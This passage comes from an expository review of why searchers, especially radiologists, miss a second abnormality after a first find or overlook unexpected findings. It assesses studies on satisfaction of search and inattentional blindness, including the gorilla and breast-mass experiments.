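Much of the radiology evidence avoids the artefact because the researchers analysed every case, as Berbaum and colleagues did in their 1990 nodule experiment. Their 1994 experiment on broken bones is less secure. According to Becker and colleagues, its effect was statistically significant only when the researchers limited the analysis to the 85% of cases in which readers had reported the additional fracture.

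Becker and colleagues suspect the same artefact in the 1994 analysis, but this is less certain than they suggest. That analysis required readers to have reported the additional fracture, but not to have reported it first. If the two detections are independent, dropping the cases where readers missed the additional fracture removes hits and misses on the subtle fracture in equal proportion, which does not bias the result. It would create a false loss only if readers who had found the subtle fracture were then more likely to miss the additional one, which would itself be satisfaction of search in the opposite direction.

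### Before blaming the first find

A study needs to measure how often people find the second target when it appears alone in otherwise identical material. The safest comparison is between all cases with the other target and all cases without it. Because the experimenter decides which version each person sees, selective counting can't produce a difference. If people find the second target no less often when the other is present, there is little reason to analyse the order of finds.

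If detection is worse when a target is added, the study has shown that adding a target causes misses, but not that *finding* it does. The 2021 review by Adamo and colleagues raises the possibility of a "mere presence effect", in which a target interferes with the search even when the searcher has not found it first. To attribute the misses to the first find, researchers must also record the order in which each person finds things and show that the hit rate after a first find falls below that person's expected rate. They also need to count false alarms, to check whether the person has merely raised their reporting threshold.

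## Why a first find makes a second harder

Researchers have three main explanations for satisfaction of search, all at least 30 years old. The explanations differ on how a first find affects the rest of the search, so each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | Effect of the first find | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Early stopping** | The searcher feels that the job is done | People search for less time after a find, and those who stop soonest miss most |
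| **Perceptual set** | The search template shifts towards things that resemble the first find | People miss a second target mainly when it looks different from the first |
| **Depleted attention** | The first find takes up attention and memory | People miss less if they can put the first find out of mind |

### Stopping too soon

The simplest test of early stopping is to time the readers. Readers who stop once they have found something should finish sooner when there are two lesions, because they will usually find one of two sooner than a single one. In 1991 Berbaum and colleagues found that readers typically inspected a chest X-ray for 46 seconds. On average they found the added nodule after 18 seconds and the native lesion after 25, while their false alarms came at around 33 seconds. They spent as long on X-rays with two lesions as on those with one or none, which seemed to count against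 early stopping.

More than 20 years later, Cain, Biggs and colleagues (2014), in *A Little Bit of History Repeating*, still listed time on task among the causes that researchers had largely ruled out. But total time is a poor test of whether readers stop early, because it includes the time they spend on the first find. A reader who examines a nodule for ten seconds and then stops searching ten seconds early takes as long as one who never saw a nodule.

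In a chest CT scan, researchers can separate the time readers spend on a nodule from the time they spend on the rest of the scan, because the nodule appears on only some of the slices. In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, Berbaum, Schartz and colleagues (2013) asked 18 radiology residents and fellows to read 70 scans with and without added nodules. Another 14 read a revised set in which the abnormalities already in the scans were more conspicuous. According to Hollingworth and colleagues, readers spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule than on the same slices without it, and about 12 seconds less on all the other slices. Their total time did not detectably change.

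The readers also missed more native abnormalities when the nodules were present, but raised fewer false alarms. The area under the ROC curve stayed the same, so these were Type II errors. The shorter search may be part of the reason. A reader who hurries through the remaining slices has fewer chances to notice a real abnormality or to mistake a harmless shadow for one, so correct detections and false alarms would both fall, much as they do when a reader becomes more reluctant to report.

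Samuel and colleagues (1995), in *Mechanism of Satisfaction of Search*, gave eight radiologists up to 30 seconds for each chest X-ray. The radiologists spent less time on X-rays with two abnormalities than on those with one, as expected if they stopped searching early after a first find. But Adamo and colleagues point out in their 2021 review that the radiologists ran out of time on more than 80% of the readings. The difference therefore comes from the minority of readings that the radiologists ended themselves, and they might have behaved differently without a deadline.

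Few searchers stop the moment they find something. The 2021 review describes an eye-tracking experiment in which people kept looking at other items after their first find, and only a small proportion of misses came from quitting immediately. The evidence is better for a weaker version of the explanation, in which people keep searching but stop too soon. In another experiment, people who searched for less time after a first find were more likely to miss the second target, even after the researchers controlled for how well each person sustained attention in a separate task.

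How long people keep searching seems to depend on whether they think there is anything left to find. In *"Satisfaction" in search*, Stothart and Brockmole (2019) sometimes asked people who had just found a target whether they expected another. According to Adamo and colleagues, those who expected one searched longer and were less likely to miss a second target.

In *Expectations Influence Visual Search* (Hartzell, 2017), 36 students learned that a circle and a square each tended to go with certain sets of targets, which differed in number and colour. They then saw one of the two shapes before searching 32 coloured letters for one or two Ts. Students who had less reason to expect a second target finished sooner and missed it more often. They also looked less at letters in colours they did not expect.

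Stopping a search early can be sensible. Cain and colleagues compare the decision to foraging, in which people try to find as much as possible in the time they have. A berry picker does well to leave a bush when its berries become hard to find, since there are other bushes, but an airport screener who moves on from a bag for the same reason may miss a bomb.

### Faces in the forest

The best evidence for early stopping comes from Hollingworth and colleagues' 2026 experiment, in which people searched forest scenes for hidden faces. The researchers made each face 60% transparent and blurred its edges into the photograph. They used a computer program to compare the face with every part of the scene, then put faint faces where the resemblance was close and obvious faces where it was weaker. Faces were happy or angry, to imitate the different kinds of abnormality a radiologist may see.

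People clicked on each face they found, rated how confident they were that it was a face, and said whether it was happy or angry. They then kept searching until they were satisfied that they had found everything. During practice, a message told them when they had clicked on an empty patch of forest. They got no feedback in the main session.

Lay searchers found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48% of those beside an obvious face. When they found the obvious face first, or found only that one, they detected 46.2% of the faint faces. Becker and colleagues' formula, which corrects for the statistical artefact, gives an expected rate of 55.4%, so the loss was still about nine percentage points. Searchers showed no clear sign of having become more reluctant to report faces. They were about as confident in the faint faces they reported beside an obvious face as in those they found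 alone, and they rarely clicked on a place without a face in either case.

The computer recorded when people were reporting a face, so the researchers could subtract that time and measure only search time. They compared scenes in which people missed a lone faint face with scenes in which they found the obvious face but missed the faint one.

| What the lay searchers did | Time spent searching | Total time, with reporting |
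|---|---|---|
| **Missed a faint face that was alone** | 16.5 seconds | 16.9 seconds |
| **Found the obvious face, missed the faint one** | 12.8 seconds | 16.9 seconds |

Searchers searched for almost four seconds less after finding a face, but the total times were the same. Comparing only the total times would have missed the early stopping.

After finding an obvious face, searchers kept looking for between 2.4 and 21.2 seconds, depending on each person's average. The researchers measured this in scenes with no faint face, so that finding one could not affect the time. People who searched longer also detected more of the faint faces in scenes with two faces (a correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match). But patient people may find more faint faces in any scene, so it is more informative to compare search time with each person's loss, meaning how much worse they did on faint faces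 beside an obvious one than on faint faces alone.

People who kept searching longer had smaller losses, but the correlation was only −0.32, so differences in search time account for about a tenth of the variation in loss. That probably understates the link, because each person saw only 12 scenes of each kind, which makes the individual losses rough estimates. However, the study did not assign search times, so something else about the people who searched longer may explain their smaller losses.

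The 18 radiologists had a larger loss than the lay searchers, finding 69% of faint faces that appeared alone and 50% of those beside an obvious face. They spent 31.9 seconds on scenes in which they missed a lone faint face, and 21.2 seconds on scenes in which they found the obvious face but missed the faint one. Because of a programming error, the computer did not record how long they took to report a face. If they took about 3.8 seconds, as the lay searchers did, they searched those scenes with two faces for about 17.5 seconds. They seem to have stopped much earlier after a find. But this comparison includes only 16 radiologists, since two had found every lone faint face, and it was impossible to check whether those who continued for longer had smaller losses.

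The time limit may have made the radiologists stop early. They used an average of 26.9 of the 30 seconds allowed per scene. The lay searchers used only 18.6, and Hollingworth and colleagues think time pressure mattered less for them. But both groups knew they had many more scenes to search, so the experiment cannot show how people would search without any limit.

The mix of scenes also gave people a reason to stop earlier after a find. Each lay searcher saw 36 scenes with an obvious face, 12 of which also had a faint one, and 24 scenes without an obvious face, 12 of which had a faint one. The chance of a faint face was therefore one in three after someone had found an obvious face, but one in two in scenes without an obvious face. Nobody told the searchers these proportions, but they may have picked them up during the experiment. In *Probing Satisfaction of Search Using a Laboratory Analog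 of Medical Image Analysis* (2023), the same group had varied how often lay searchers saw scenes with two faces. As predicted, the loss was larger for people who saw fewer of them.

Early stopping may not explain the whole loss. Lay searchers who found a faint face on its own took 7.6 seconds on average, so cutting a search from 16.5 seconds to 12.8 would make them miss only the faces they find later. Hollingworth and colleagues conclude that early stopping was a substantial cause in their task and do not rule out others. They say that only experiments with radiologists and real medical images can establish how much early stopping contributes in radiology.

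### Looking for more of the same

Adamo and colleagues describe a simulated baggage search by Biggs and Mitroff's group, with nearly 100 kinds of target. Some pairs of targets were identical, such as two pistols, while others shared only a colour or a category, such as a gun and bullets. People missed fewer second targets when the two were similar, and the improvement was greatest when they were identical. This similarity would not matter if the first find changed only how long people searched.

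The effect persisted even when the targets were identical, as when Fleck and colleagues' students searched for two faint Ts. Perceptual set therefore can't be the only cause, because a searcher whose template has shifted towards the first target should be good at finding another just like it.

The evidence from radiology is weaker. Adamo and colleagues cite an experiment with X-rays of accident victims in which a first fracture interfered less with finding a second when both were minor than when one was major. They suggest that an obvious fracture primes the reader to look for other obvious ones. However, in Berbaum and colleagues' experiments with simulated accident victims, minor fractures made readers worse at finding subtle ones, and severe injuries had no detectable effect. Neither experiment controlled how much the fractures looked alike, and an injury's severity is a poor guide to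 its appearance.

The virtual mammograms allow a more direct comparison, because each image with two lesions had either two of the same kind or a mass and a calcification. Students missed more second lesions when the two differed in kind, but experienced participants did not. Both groups took longer to find a second lesion of a different kind. On average, students found it 10.8 seconds after the first, compared with 5.8 seconds for one of the same kind. For experienced participants, the averages were 5.7 and 3.9 seconds. Adamo and colleagues take this to mean that the first lesion altered the experienced participants' search template too, but that they recovered from it.

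The longer gap could also arise if calcifications are easier to see than masses. In a mixed pair, people would then tend to find the calcification first and have the mass left to find, whereas in matching pairs the second lesion is equally likely to be either. The second find would therefore take longer in mixed pairs even if the first had no effect on the template. The timing also comes only from people who found second lesions of both sorts, which excluded more than a quarter of the participants.

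### Attention still on the first find

Searchers may also do worse because part of their attention remains on the first find. Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for found targets interferes with subsequent performance in multiple-target visual search*, tested two versions of this idea. The found target may stay conspicuous and keep drawing the eye, or remembering it may use up working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

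Cain and Mitroff found that people were better at finding another target when the one they had already found was removed from the screen. They also did better when the found target turned a colour that nothing else had, although this made it more conspicuous. They did no better when it was replaced with an ordinary distractor. If the found target had caused misses by drawing the eye, the replacement should have helped and the unique colour should have made things worse. Cain and Mitroff conclude that memory matters more. Removing the found target or giving it a unique colour spares people the effort of remembering which item they have already found. When it turns into a distractor, they still remember it.

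Removing the found target did not eliminate the loss, so in their 2014 experiments Cain and colleagues split one search into several. When a person clicked on a T, the display disappeared and came back without that T after three to five other displays. People found the faint T as often in displays that had contained two Ts as in displays that had contained only one. This was true of both Duke University volunteers and airport security officers tested at work.

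Cain and colleagues attribute this to working memory, which the other displays would have cleared. But the result also fits the other explanations. When a display comes back after several others, people treat it as a new search, so they have less reason to stop early and their search template may no longer resemble the first find. They also get a second look at the display. The experiment therefore supports splitting a search more strongly than it supports any one explanation of why splitting works.

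The attentional blink is a shorter-lived kind of interference. When people watch letters flash by in one place and spot a target, they often miss another that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Self-Induced Attentional Blink*, found a similar effect in people searching a still display of Ts and Ls. They were more likely to miss a second T if their eyes landed on it within roughly that interval of landing on the first. People with longer attentional blinks in a separate test also missed more second targets.

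The attentional blink can account for only some of the misses, since readers see many second targets much later or never look at them. In the study by Berbaum and colleagues, readers found the native lesion an average of seven seconds after the nodule, when any blink caused by the nodule would be long over. A radiologist who spends several seconds describing a nodule before moving on should not be vulnerable to the blink.

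Depleted attention should do the most harm when the second target is hard to see. In another experiment reported by Adamo and colleagues, clutter around a T made it harder to find if people had already found another T, but not if it was the only one. Finding the first T also reduced detection of the second by more when the letters moved. When Adamo and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had tested the depleted-attention explanation directly in radiologists. They also criticize it for not explaining why the first find would keep using attention after the searcher has reported it.

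### What radiologists' eyes show

Eye tracking can help separate these explanations. If early stopping is the cause, readers should often miss lesions because they never looked at them. If the first find interferes with recognition, readers should look at the lesions but fail to recognize them.

In Samuel and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists looked at about 90% of the nodules they missed. They were worse at detecting nodules when the X-ray also contained a native abnormality (P < .005), but adding nodules did not make them worse at detecting native abnormalities. The researchers attribute this to obvious abnormalities capturing attention at the expense of subtle ones. The radiologists looked at missed nodules for a long time on otherwise normal X-rays, but more briefly when there was also a native abnormality. This is a sign of depleted attention, though the 30-second deadline may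 also have hurried them.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, found that adding a nodule to a chest X-ray did not shorten the time radiologists spent looking at the native abnormalities they missed. They recorded the eye movements of 20 radiologists reading ten X-rays, each with and without an added nodule. Radiologists looked at missed abnormalities for 7.8 seconds when the nodule was present and 7.5 seconds when it was not. They also spent almost as long on abnormalities they missed beside a nodule (9.4 seconds, counting up to the time of report) as on those they detected when there was no nodule (9.5 seconds). A lack of viewing time therefore seems unlikely to explain these misses, although only nine of the X-rays had a native abnormality, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference.

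Kundel, Nodine and Toto (1999) reached a similar conclusion in a later experiment, *Eye-position study of the effects of a verbal prompt and pictorial backgrounds*. They concluded that prominent abnormalities interfered with recognising a nodule's features but did not alter how radiologists searched for nodules.

By contrast, students who search for letters never look at about half of the second targets they miss, according to Adamo and colleagues. The T and L displays give no clue to where a target is likely to be, while radiologists know which parts of an X-ray to check. A T is also easy to recognise once someone looks at it, whereas a faint nodule can look like ordinary tissue even after several seconds. Where people look may therefore explain more of the misses in letter searches, while failures of recognition may explain more of those on X-rays.

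### The first find as a template

In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues tried to combine the three explanations in what they call the attentional template theory. The idea had appeared earlier in *Grabbing Your Attention*, a doctoral dissertation at Duke University, as the "Flux Capacitor theory". Before a search, someone with practice can keep the search template in long-term memory, where it takes little effort to maintain. When they find a target, it becomes an active template in working memory. Three consequences should follow:

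- The searcher's attention goes to things that resemble the first find, so dissimilar targets are harder to notice.
- Keeping the template active takes up working memory and attention, so any further target is harder to recognise.
- The template fades with time, so people who search for longer after the first find should miss less.

This explains why searchers can miss a second target even when it is the same as the first, which perceptual set does not explain. It also gives a reason why attention would stay on a target that the searcher has already reported. Adamo and colleagues connect it with "runs" in experiments where people collect many targets of several kinds and tend to pick up several of one kind before switching to another.

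The theory leads to predictions that nobody had tested by 2021. The loss should shrink gradually as the second target becomes more like the first, rather than only when the two match exactly. Just after a first find, people should also be better at finding similar targets than dissimilar ones, but the difference should disappear as they keep searching. The virtual mammogram experiment tested only part of this, and only the students' misses followed the prediction. Adamo and colleagues' explanation is that experienced readers switch templates sooner. That may be true, but if either result can fit the theory, the experiment is a weak test of it.

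Hollingworth and colleagues object that the template theory gives early stopping no significant role. Both sides agree that people who search for longer after a first find miss less. The template theory holds that the extra time lets the first find fade from working memory, while the early-stopping account holds that it lets people look in more places. An experiment could test this by blanking the screen for a few seconds after the first find, then giving everyone the same amount of time to continue. If the template theory is right, the pause should help even though it adds no searching time. If only extra searching time helps, that would favour early stopping.

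### Which cause matters when

Each explanation has some support, but none accounts for all the results, so several causes are probably at work. Their importance seems to depend on the task. Early stopping should matter most when people cannot tell whether they have searched everything, when they have other cases waiting, and when they seldom meet a second target. Hollingworth and colleagues think these conditions explain why they found early stopping so clearly. A search of a forest scene has no obvious end, unlike a search of 25 letters, which a person can check one by one.

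These conditions are also common in hospitals, where radiologists have many images to read and limited time. But on chest X-rays, radiologists have often looked at the abnormality they miss, sometimes for many seconds, so stopping early doesn't explain these misses well by itself. It might still contribute if it keeps them from going back to a doubtful shadow. CT scans have many more images, and the shorter time radiologists spend on the remaining slices is better evidence that stopping early matters there.

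Expectation overlaps with the other explanations, because a reader who doubts there is anything else to find may stop sooner, look in fewer places and demand more evidence before reporting a shadow. Demanding more evidence would cause more misses (Type II errors) even if the reader searched just as thoroughly.

### What each cause would call for

If people stop too soon, they need more time after the first find and a reason to use it. Reviewers could be told how often similar cases contain a second target, or given more cases that do. A minimum time per case seems less promising. Hartzell lists it among the measures that have failed to reduce misses significantly, and people can wait out the remaining time without expecting to find anything. Measuring how long they search after a find would probably be better, since they can use up a minimum for the whole case examining and reporting the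 first target.

If perceptual set causes the misses, the remedy would be to search again for each kind of target, starting with those least like the first find. Someone who has just found a calcification would look next for masses. Experienced readers may already do this. Telling people to keep looking would not be enough, because they might just look for more of the same.

If the first find occupies attention and memory, people should record it at once, so they don't have to remember it, and then get it out of sight. Adamo and colleagues suggest software that covers an abnormality after the reader has marked it, though that could also hide something beside it. A more thorough remedy is to put the case aside and return to it after several others. US airport screeners already do something similar. When they notice a suspicious item in an X-ray of a bag, they remove the item and X-ray the bag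 again, a practice that partly inspired Cain and colleagues' experiment.

Searching again takes time and won't catch everything. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, a conference abstract, people searched each display of 24 letters twice. They missed a target both times in 17.8% of the displays when one target T was obvious and the other faint, and in 4.8%, about the rate expected by chance, when both were obvious. So some faint targets are hard to find on any attempt, and a better image or more training may help more with those than another look.

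A reader who notices the second target but decides it isn't worth reporting needs a different remedy, which is a rule for how much evidence justifies a report. They apply this rule to each suspicious area as if it were the only one in the case.

Handing the case to another person doesn't solve the problem either. A second reader who starts afresh will probably notice the same obvious abnormality first, and may then miss the same subtle one. To avoid this, the second reader would need a version of the case with the first find removed, or a specific instruction to look for something else.

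## Missing what one is not looking for

Telling a second reader to look for something different draws their attention away from other things. The best-known demonstration comes from outside medicine. In *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), people watched a film of two teams passing basketballs, one team in white and the other in black, and counted one team's passes. Partway through, a woman in a gorilla suit walked into the game, thumped her chest and walked off. About half of the viewers didn't notice her.

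In the 1970s, the psychologist Ulric Neisser had used a similar film in which a woman strolled through the game carrying an open umbrella. Only 6 of 28 people following the passes reported her. People who just watched the film always saw her, so following the passes made the others miss her.

Those viewers were new to the task. One might expect radiologists to do better, because they have spent years learning to notice what is wrong with an image.

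### A gorilla in the lung

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules. Each scan contained about ten nodules, and the radiologists had roughly three minutes to scroll through it. The last scan also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, on five of its 239 slices. The researchers then asked the radiologists what they had noticed, in three increasingly specific questions. Twenty of the 24 had not seen the gorilla.

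More than half of those 20 had looked straight at the gorilla. According to Wu and Wolfe, they spent nearly six seconds on average on the slices that contained it, and their eyes rested on the gorilla itself for about a third of a second. That is well under Kundel and Nodine's 600-millisecond cut-off, so most of these misses look like recognition errors.

The researchers gave the same scans to 25 people with no medical training, who found fewer nodules than the radiologists. None of the 25 saw the gorilla, while four radiologists did, but this is slim evidence that expertise helps people notice it. Four people picked at random from the 49 participants would all be radiologists about one time in 20.

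A much larger survey had a similar result. In *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024), 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees worked through five simulated patients online. The last patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head hidden in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people (4.9%) mentioned it. But the researchers only asked whether people had any comments on the case, so some may have seen the head and not mentioned it. The X-ray was also one item in a file with a medical history, a heart tracing and blood tests.

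### A tumour instead of a gorilla

Radiologists objected that gorillas do not occur in lungs, whereas a reader looking for pneumonia knows that the patient may also have cancer. Testing with a gorilla could therefore overestimate how often experts miss things that matter.

In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) replaced the gorilla with real disease. They asked 50 radiologists, about half of them in training, to click on every lung nodule of three millimetres or more in a series of chest CT scans. The last scan came from a patient who had 11 nodules, swollen lymph nodes and a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. The mass was visible on 17 of the 66 slices and was about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

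The researchers then asked whether this scan had seemed different from the others and whether it showed any other medically relevant findings. Finally, they asked directly about signs of breast cancer and of swollen lymph nodes. To check that the abnormalities were visible, they showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists online, who ticked what they saw on a list that included lung nodules, a breast mass, swollen lymph nodes and pneumonia.

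| | Told to mark lung nodules (50 radiologists) | Given a list of abnormalities (30 radiologists) |
|---|---|---|
| **Missed the breast mass** | 33 (66%) | 1 (3%) |
| **Missed the swollen lymph nodes** | 15 (30%) | 3 (10%) |

Nobody in the second group reported a mass or swollen nodes in the normal scan, so they were not just ticking everything. The difference for the breast mass is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for the lymph nodes is less certain (p = .053).

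The true miss rate in the first group may be slightly higher. Two of the 17 radiologists who said the scan showed signs of breast cancer had just said they noticed no other medically relevant findings, so they may have been going along with the question. But the result comes from only one scan, the radiologists knew no patient depended on them, and they had just searched several scans in a row for nodules.

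The list both widened the task and named the mass. The experiment therefore shows that radiologists can easily see the mass when prompted, but not how many would find it if told only to report anything abnormal. Ordinary practice is closer to that instruction, and readers still miss many abnormalities. Hults and colleagues describe a study in which brain and nerve specialists, doing routine readings of MRI scans from 60 patients known to have lesions, missed the lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who had been told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55 or 56 of the 60 patients, on average.

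Missed incidental findings are a practical problem because they are common. Williams and colleagues cite a review that found them on about a quarter of diagnostic images. Many are harmless, and following them up can cause worry and unnecessary treatment, so some doctors want radiologists to focus on the question they were asked. The breast mass shows that radiologists who do so could miss something serious. Williams and colleagues also suggest that courts judging whether a radiologist was negligent should consider what the radiologist was told to look for.

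Withholding the reason for a scan would not be a good remedy. Williams and colleagues cite a large body of research in which knowing a patient's history helped readers detect related abnormalities. They suggest using checklists to attend to one thing at a time.

### What gets through

A radiologist's search template for a nodule is small, white and round, so it does not direct attention to a gorilla or to a mass the size of an orange. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong this effect can be with simple shapes. People counted how often either the black or the white squares on a screen bounced off the edges, and then a new black or white shape crossed the screen for five seconds. When the new shape was the colour they were following, 29% of people missed it, compared with 87% when it was the other colour.

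People who count the black team's passes are more likely to notice the gorilla, which is also black, according to eCampusOntario's *Failures of Awareness*. The similarity does not have to be exact. In another experiment that Hults and colleagues describe, people following black shapes and ignoring white ones noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and people following white shapes did the reverse. Even an object with a unique colour could go unnoticed, as about 30% of people following black or white shapes missed a red cross.

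People can notice an unexpected item because of its meaning even when its appearance would not draw their attention. Simons and Chabris report that people in inattentional blindness experiments usually notice their own name when it appears unexpectedly, but tend to miss it if one letter is changed.

Location probably matters too. Williams and colleagues suggest that radiologists missed the breast mass more often than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall, where nobody looks for lung nodules. A radiologist quoted in Radiology Today agreed that errors are more likely when the target is somewhere the reader doesn't expect. But the mass and the nodes also looked different, so one scan cannot show whether location was the reason. Simons and Chabris found that people noticed the gorilla about as often whether or not it was close to the players they were watching. Later experiments,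 though, found that people notice unexpected objects less often when the objects are further from the focus of attention.

People also miss more when the main task is harder. In one of the studies that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture. Sixteen of the 34 surgeons who simply watched noticed the swab, compared with 3 of the 39 who counted the movements of two instruments. About 90% of each group noticed a stitch in the centre of the picture, so counting mainly affected what they noticed at the edge.

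Aids that direct attention can also make people miss what they are not looking for. In another study, surgeons steered a camera through a model of a head, some with an ordinary display and some with outlines of arteries and nerves drawn over the picture. The surgeons with the outlines steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either a loose screw or a nerve in the wrong place, compared with 12 of 17 surgeons with the ordinary display.

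Widening the task helps only up to a point, because a broad category gives people only a vague idea of what to look for. Wu and Wolfe describe a laboratory version of the incidental finding problem in which people looked for three specific pictures and for anything in three broad categories, such as animals, hats or fruit. They found the specific pictures easily but missed over 30% of the category items, even though they knew to look for those categories. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog of the incidental finding problem*, people kept missing 20–40% of such items over dozens of trials, despite several attempts to fix the problem.

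Making readers look at more of the image may not help much either. The radiologists who missed the breast mass examined 44% of the scan on average, and those who noticed it examined 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. The eyes of those who missed the mass rested on it for about half a second, compared with 2.3 seconds for those who noticed it. The longer looks may be a result of noticing the mass, since people tend to keep looking at something that has caught their attention.

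### Experts and novices

Studies comparing experts with novices have had mixed results on whether expertise helps people notice unexpected objects. Practice makes the main task easier, which should leave more attention for anything else. When Neisser's viewers had practised on two similar films, 48% of them noticed the woman with the umbrella, compared with 21% of those without practice. But experts also learn what to ignore, which may include an unexpected object.

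| Main task | Unexpected thing | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting basketball passes** | Person in a gorilla suit | 15 of 24 (63%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| **Carrying out a traffic stop** | Gun on the dashboard | 50 of 75 (67%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |
| **Watching a security video** | Woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 17 of 43 (40%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| **Monitoring a patient in surgery** | Patient's head moving | 13 of 31 (42%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
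| **Judging whether a road scene is safe** | Rubbish bin | 0 of 32 (0%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |

The experts were, in order, basketball players, police officers, soldiers who monitored security cameras, anaesthesiologists and paramedics trained in emergency driving. The novices included students, police trainees and members of the public.

Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022), in *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, combined 14 such samples totaling 1,153 people. Among novices, 62% missed the unexpected thing, compared with 56% of experts. The experts' odds of noticing it were 1.33 times those of novices, but the plausible range ran from 0.78 to 2.28, which includes no difference. The studies varied so much that, in a new setting, the experts' odds could be anywhere from a quarter of the novices' to almost seven times as high.

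Across all 14 samples, it made no notable difference whether the unexpected thing was relevant to the experts' field. The paramedics' results fit the idea that relevance helps, since they noticed pedestrians somewhat more often than the public did (55% against 42%) but never noticed the bin. The anaesthesiologists, however, did worse than medical students at noticing a patient moving during surgery, even though such movement matters in their work.

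Comparisons between experts and novices are also hard to interpret because experts are usually older and find the main task easier. Comparing people within one profession, as Williams and colleagues did, is more informative. The radiologists who noticed the breast mass averaged 12.8 years of experience and those who missed it 12.1, and the two groups found about the same share of the nodules. Specialists in chest imaging did no better than others. In the survey of 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees, 5.4% of those with up to five years of experience mentioned the gorilla, as did 2.7% of those with 16 or more. Too few people mentioned it to conclude that experience made them more likely to miss it, but there is no sign that experience helped.

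In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) tested whether experts overlook what they have been trained to disregard. They asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. In the sixth pair, one of the prints contained an image of a gorilla. For half of the participants, the gorilla was about a centimetre tall and appeared in an unimportant area near the edge. For the rest, it covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure, which analysts learn to ignore because pressure varies from one print to the next.

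Six of 20 analysts and 4 of 20 novices noticed the small gorilla, which is not a reliable difference. Only 2 of 20 analysts noticed the large one, compared with 9 of 20 novices (p = .022), though the analysts spent twice as long on the pair. They were also more accurate at the task itself, with 93% of their judgements correct against 69% for the novices. Robson and Tangen conclude that the analysts missed the gorilla because of their expertise. National Geographic made a similar point about the original radiology study, arguing that narrow attention makes expert radiologists useful.

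The result needs to be replicated. Each group had 20 people, and the researchers had made competing predictions that covered most possible outcomes. The difference was significant when they counted people who mentioned the gorilla in answer to later questions, but not when they counted only those who mentioned it while comparing the prints. The analysts were also about 20 years older than the novices, and older people may be more prone to inattentional blindness. But if age were the whole explanation, the analysts should also have done worse with the small gorilla.

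### What counts as not noticing

Hults and colleagues set strict conditions for a test of inattentional blindness. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without detecting it, and researchers must ask them directly whether they noticed it. All 14 medical papers in their review failed at least one condition or left it unclear whether they had met it. Radiologists know that a chest scan may show a breast mass, for example, so they may have been giving some attention to that possibility. If so, they missed it because their attention was divided, which Hults and colleagues treat as a different kind of failure.

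Many of the studies also included more than one unexpected object, which makes their miss rates hard to interpret. Suppose half of all surgeons would notice a stray screw on its own, and half would notice a stray wire on its own. If noticing one has no effect on noticing the other, 75% will notice at least one when both are present. A surgeon who spots the screw may also start looking for other oddities and so find the wire.

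Why a doctor missed something affects what might help. Tests of attention and memory predict how well people divide their attention, and people who are better at staying vigilant miss fewer second targets, so an employer could select for these abilities. But when Hults and colleagues combined 38 papers on inattentional blindness, such tests were poor predictors of who would notice an unexpected object. The group suggests adding a reviewer who has different expectations or a different task.

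Researchers also disagree about why some people say they noticed nothing. They may never have seen the object, or, as Wolfe proposed in 1999, they may have seen it and forgotten it at once. Simons and Chabris cite an earlier experiment with the umbrella woman as evidence against forgetting. About a third of viewers reported her whether the film stopped just after she left or ran to the end, but only 7% did when it stopped while she was still on the screen. Forgetting should have been least likely in that case, although those viewers also had less time to notice her.

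Nartker and colleagues raise a third possibility, that people have some impression of the object but are too unsure to say so. They ran five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer after seeing it for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared at one side. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Sixty-eight of the 107 (64%) were right, when guessing would give about half.

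One would expect that score if 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, or if all of them had a faint impression of the line. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because each person answered only once. Later experiments showed that the effect was not limited to hesitant people. Among 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing, about 60% still chose the correct side.

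The advantage was much smaller when the unexpected object moved across the screen for five seconds while people counted bouncing squares. In the largest experiment of this kind, people who denied noticing a new shape did slightly better than chance on its colour (d′ = 0.12) and its form (d′ = 0.23). If they favoured neither answer, they would have been right about 52 and 55 times in 100. They did no better than chance at saying which side it had been on.

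Some people in these experiments were shown no extra object but were still asked whether they had noticed one. Their answers gave a false alarm rate, which earlier studies lacked, and the researchers could use it to estimate how cautious people were about reporting an object. In the largest experiment, 71% of those shown a new shape said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those shown none. With the same sensitivity (d′) and no bias towards either answer, the figures would have been about 84% and 16%. Caution therefore accounts for some of the misses, but on this calculation about one person in six would still have missed the shape.

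Nartker and colleagues conclude that inattention weakens perception but does not eliminate it. They tentatively favour the view that people are faintly aware of what they deny noticing, but acknowledge that people might instead be using information that never became conscious.

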